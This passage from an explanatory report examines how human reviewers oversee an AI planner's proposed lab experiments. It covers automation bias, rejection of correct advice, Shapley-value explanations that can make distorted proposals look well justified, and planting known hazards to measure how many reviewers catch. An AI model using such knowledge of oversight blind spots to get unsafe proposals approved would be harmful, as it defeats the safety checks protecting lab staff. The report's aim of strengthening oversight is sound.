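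Two reviewers who each caught 80% of hazards independently would together miss only 0.4 of the 10, but people with similar training tend to miss the same things. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), 15 experts predicted which of two web-page designs had won in real tests. They agreed far more than chance would explain, yet their predictions were no better than chance. Dooskin estimates that they were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. The work comes from a company that sells automated predictions, and web design is very different from chemistry. Still, a safety engineer is probably a better second reviewer than another chemist from the same group.

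### Accepting a suggestion too readily

The worked example assumes that the reviewer's judgement doesn't depend on who made the proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is a reason to doubt that.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimate in view. The program improved their accuracy overall, but about 7% of the time, wrong advice overturned an estimate that the expert had originally got right. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

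The experts had a time limit for half of the images. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts relied more on the program. More experienced experts relied on it less. A reviewer with six minutes per proposal works under similar pressure, although judging whether an experiment is dangerous is a different task from estimating a percentage.

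Recommendations can also shift how readily people say yes without changing their overall performance. In the experiment reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who saw no recommendations kept a cautious threshold for saying yes, while those who saw them became more lenient. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling cases apart but did not change their threshold. A laboratory that tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy could miss such a shift.

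The effort it takes to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work. In the simple override arrangement, an expert who rejects every candidate has to name another experiment, so refusing takes more work than accepting. Software could instead let the reviewer refuse with one click and have the planner find a replacement.

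Many studies of automation bias may overstate how much it would affect reviewers of proposed experiments, because they recruited online workers with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. When other studies with such experts and tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker. A chemist reviewing reactions in their own laboratory is more like those experts than like an online worker.

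### Refusing a good suggestion

People also reject correct advice, and this may be the more common mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. One group accepted wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook problems that the system fails to mention, which is the main danger when a reviewer sees only flagged proposals.

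Worrying about how they appear to others can make people reject good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI system's recommendations were 85% accurate. Those in the group meant to feel this worry followed the recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance was 2.7 points lower, at 78.2%. A rough calculation in the paper implies that the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time.

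Some overrides are justified, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, describes research in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. When the researchers gave a statistical model extra details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, it predicted the successful judges' decisions better and the other judges' decisions worse. The successful judges had apparently used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, much as a dose-escalation committee can consider near misses that its model doesn't record.

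A laboratory can look for the same pattern if reviewers write down the reason for each refusal. A reason such as "the cooling pipe is partly blocked" adds information that the planner doesn't have, whereas "this looks odd" may only mean that the planner is exploring.

### Why sound exploration looks wrong

Many exploratory proposals have a lower predicted yield than an experiment the laboratory has already run. For example, the planner chose condition B when B had only a 12% chance of beating the record. A reviewer who watched many proposals like B would see about seven in eight fail to beat the record, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the planner was bad at choosing experiments.

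Experts can't reliably predict the results of new experiments. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) built 405 questions from experiments in physics, biology and chemistry published after March 2025. Experts, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own specialities and were right about 20% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought were impossible to predict without running the experiment to about 80% on those they thought were very predictable.

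An expert's confident prediction therefore deserves some weight, although the battery researchers' mistaken theories show that experts can be wrong about unfamiliar materials. "I can't see why this would work" is a much weaker objection, because it applies to most experiments worth running for the information they would provide.

Language models released by the end of 2025 scored 14% to 26% on the same questions, but their accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A laboratory therefore couldn't rely on one of these models to flag for review the proposals that the model was likely to get wrong. Newer models may do better.

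Experts may still be good at recognising danger, because the questions tested whether they could predict results, not accidents. About 60% of the questions also required a number or a written explanation, which is harder than answering yes or no. A chemist who can't predict what a reaction will yield may still know that the solvent is above its flash point. Overseers should therefore ask what the worst outcome could be, rather than whether the experiment will work.

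### How a planner can justify a proposal

The simplest way to justify a proposal is to show the reviewer its predicted result and the uncertainty of that prediction. The reviewer can then see that a proposal is exploratory, but not which of its settings make it so. Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, divide a proposal's acquisition score among its settings using Shapley values, a method from game theory for fairly dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together.

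Let $v(S)$ be the average score when the settings in a group $S$ take their proposed values and all the others vary across the design space. With $p$ settings in total, forming the set $P$, the contribution of setting $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-1-|S|)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the score from adding setting $j$ to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that $\phi_j$ is the average change over every order in which the settings could be added. The contributions of all the settings add up to the candidate's score minus the average score in the design space.

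Suppose condition B has just two settings, temperature and catalyst loading. With $\kappa=2$, its score is 76, and the average score is 68. Fixing only the temperature at its proposed value gives 71, and fixing only the catalyst loading gives 70. Temperature therefore adds 3 points if it comes first (71 − 68) and 6 if it comes second (76 − 70), so its contribution is the average, 4.5. The same calculation gives 3.5 for catalyst loading, and the two contributions add up to the 8-point difference between B's score and the average score.

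The upper confidence bound is a sum of two parts, so each contribution can also be split into a part from the predicted yield and a part from the uncertainty. In this example, the split might be:

| Setting | From predicted yield | From uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.5 | +5.0 | +4.5 |
| Catalyst loading | +2.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
| Both | +2.0 | +6.0 | +8.0 |

The planner proposed this catalyst loading mostly because it predicts a better yield, but it proposed this temperature only to find out what happens there. A chemist who already knows what happens at that temperature has a good reason to object. The table doesn't cover hazards, though, and would look the same if the vessel were open and the solvent above its flash point. If a mislabelled vial has distorted the surrogate model, the table will still show an equally clear explanation of the distorted score.

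### Better decisions or only more trust?

Rodemann and colleagues tested the idea on settings for a back-support suit, using preferences collected earlier from 15 people. The simulated human was a second Bayesian optimiser with extra data. It stepped in when the ratio of the two settings' contributions differed from its own by more than a factor of two. For all 15 people, this team found better settings than the planner alone or teams that intervened by other rules, and the advantage was statistically significant for 10 of them. When the researchers greatly reduced the simulated human's prior knowledge, every team did worse than the planner alone. They have yet to test the idea with real users.

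In the online cooking study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, real people started from a planner's slightly wrong settings for a simulated egg cooker and had five attempts to correct them. They succeeded in 29% of tasks without an explanation and in 54% with one. Their trust in the system also rose by a smaller but statistically significant amount.

That is evidence of better decisions, but not of better review. The explanations used rules instead of Shapley values, and they gave participants part of the answer by listing which settings to adjust and within what range. Participants also always did the tasks with explanations second, when they had had more practice. None of the explanations was deliberately misleading, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed a bad one. In the battery study, where CoExBO did best with its explanations switched on,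 the experts were likewise choosing between promising candidates, not looking for dangerous ones.

Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI system's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw explanations accepted more of the AI system's decisions, including incorrect ones, and their final decisions were no more accurate. The same review cites evidence that explanations raise trust mainly when a decision surprises the user. Exploratory proposals are often surprising, so an explanation may make a reviewer more likely to accept one, whether it is sound or dangerous.

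### Testing reviewers in the laboratory

Nobody seems to have measured how many hazardous proposals a laboratory reviewer catches, or how many harmless ones the reviewer stops. The 80% and 5% in the worked example are invented, and the measured rates of automation bias and needless overrides come from pathology, a military academy and online experiments. The closest laboratory evidence is about other mistakes. The battery researchers judged which recipes were promising, not which were dangerous. The droplet campaign is only one case, but its operator missed the rule that recorded failed measurements as 180°, despite approving the work in small steps.

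A laboratory could test its own reviewers by disconnecting the robot and adding known hazards to a queue of ordinary proposals. It would need many planted hazards for a precise estimate. A reviewer who caught 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, while catching 40 of 50 would narrow the range to about 66% to 90%. Even then, the measured rate might be too high, because reviewers who know the queue contains planted hazards probably look harder than usual.
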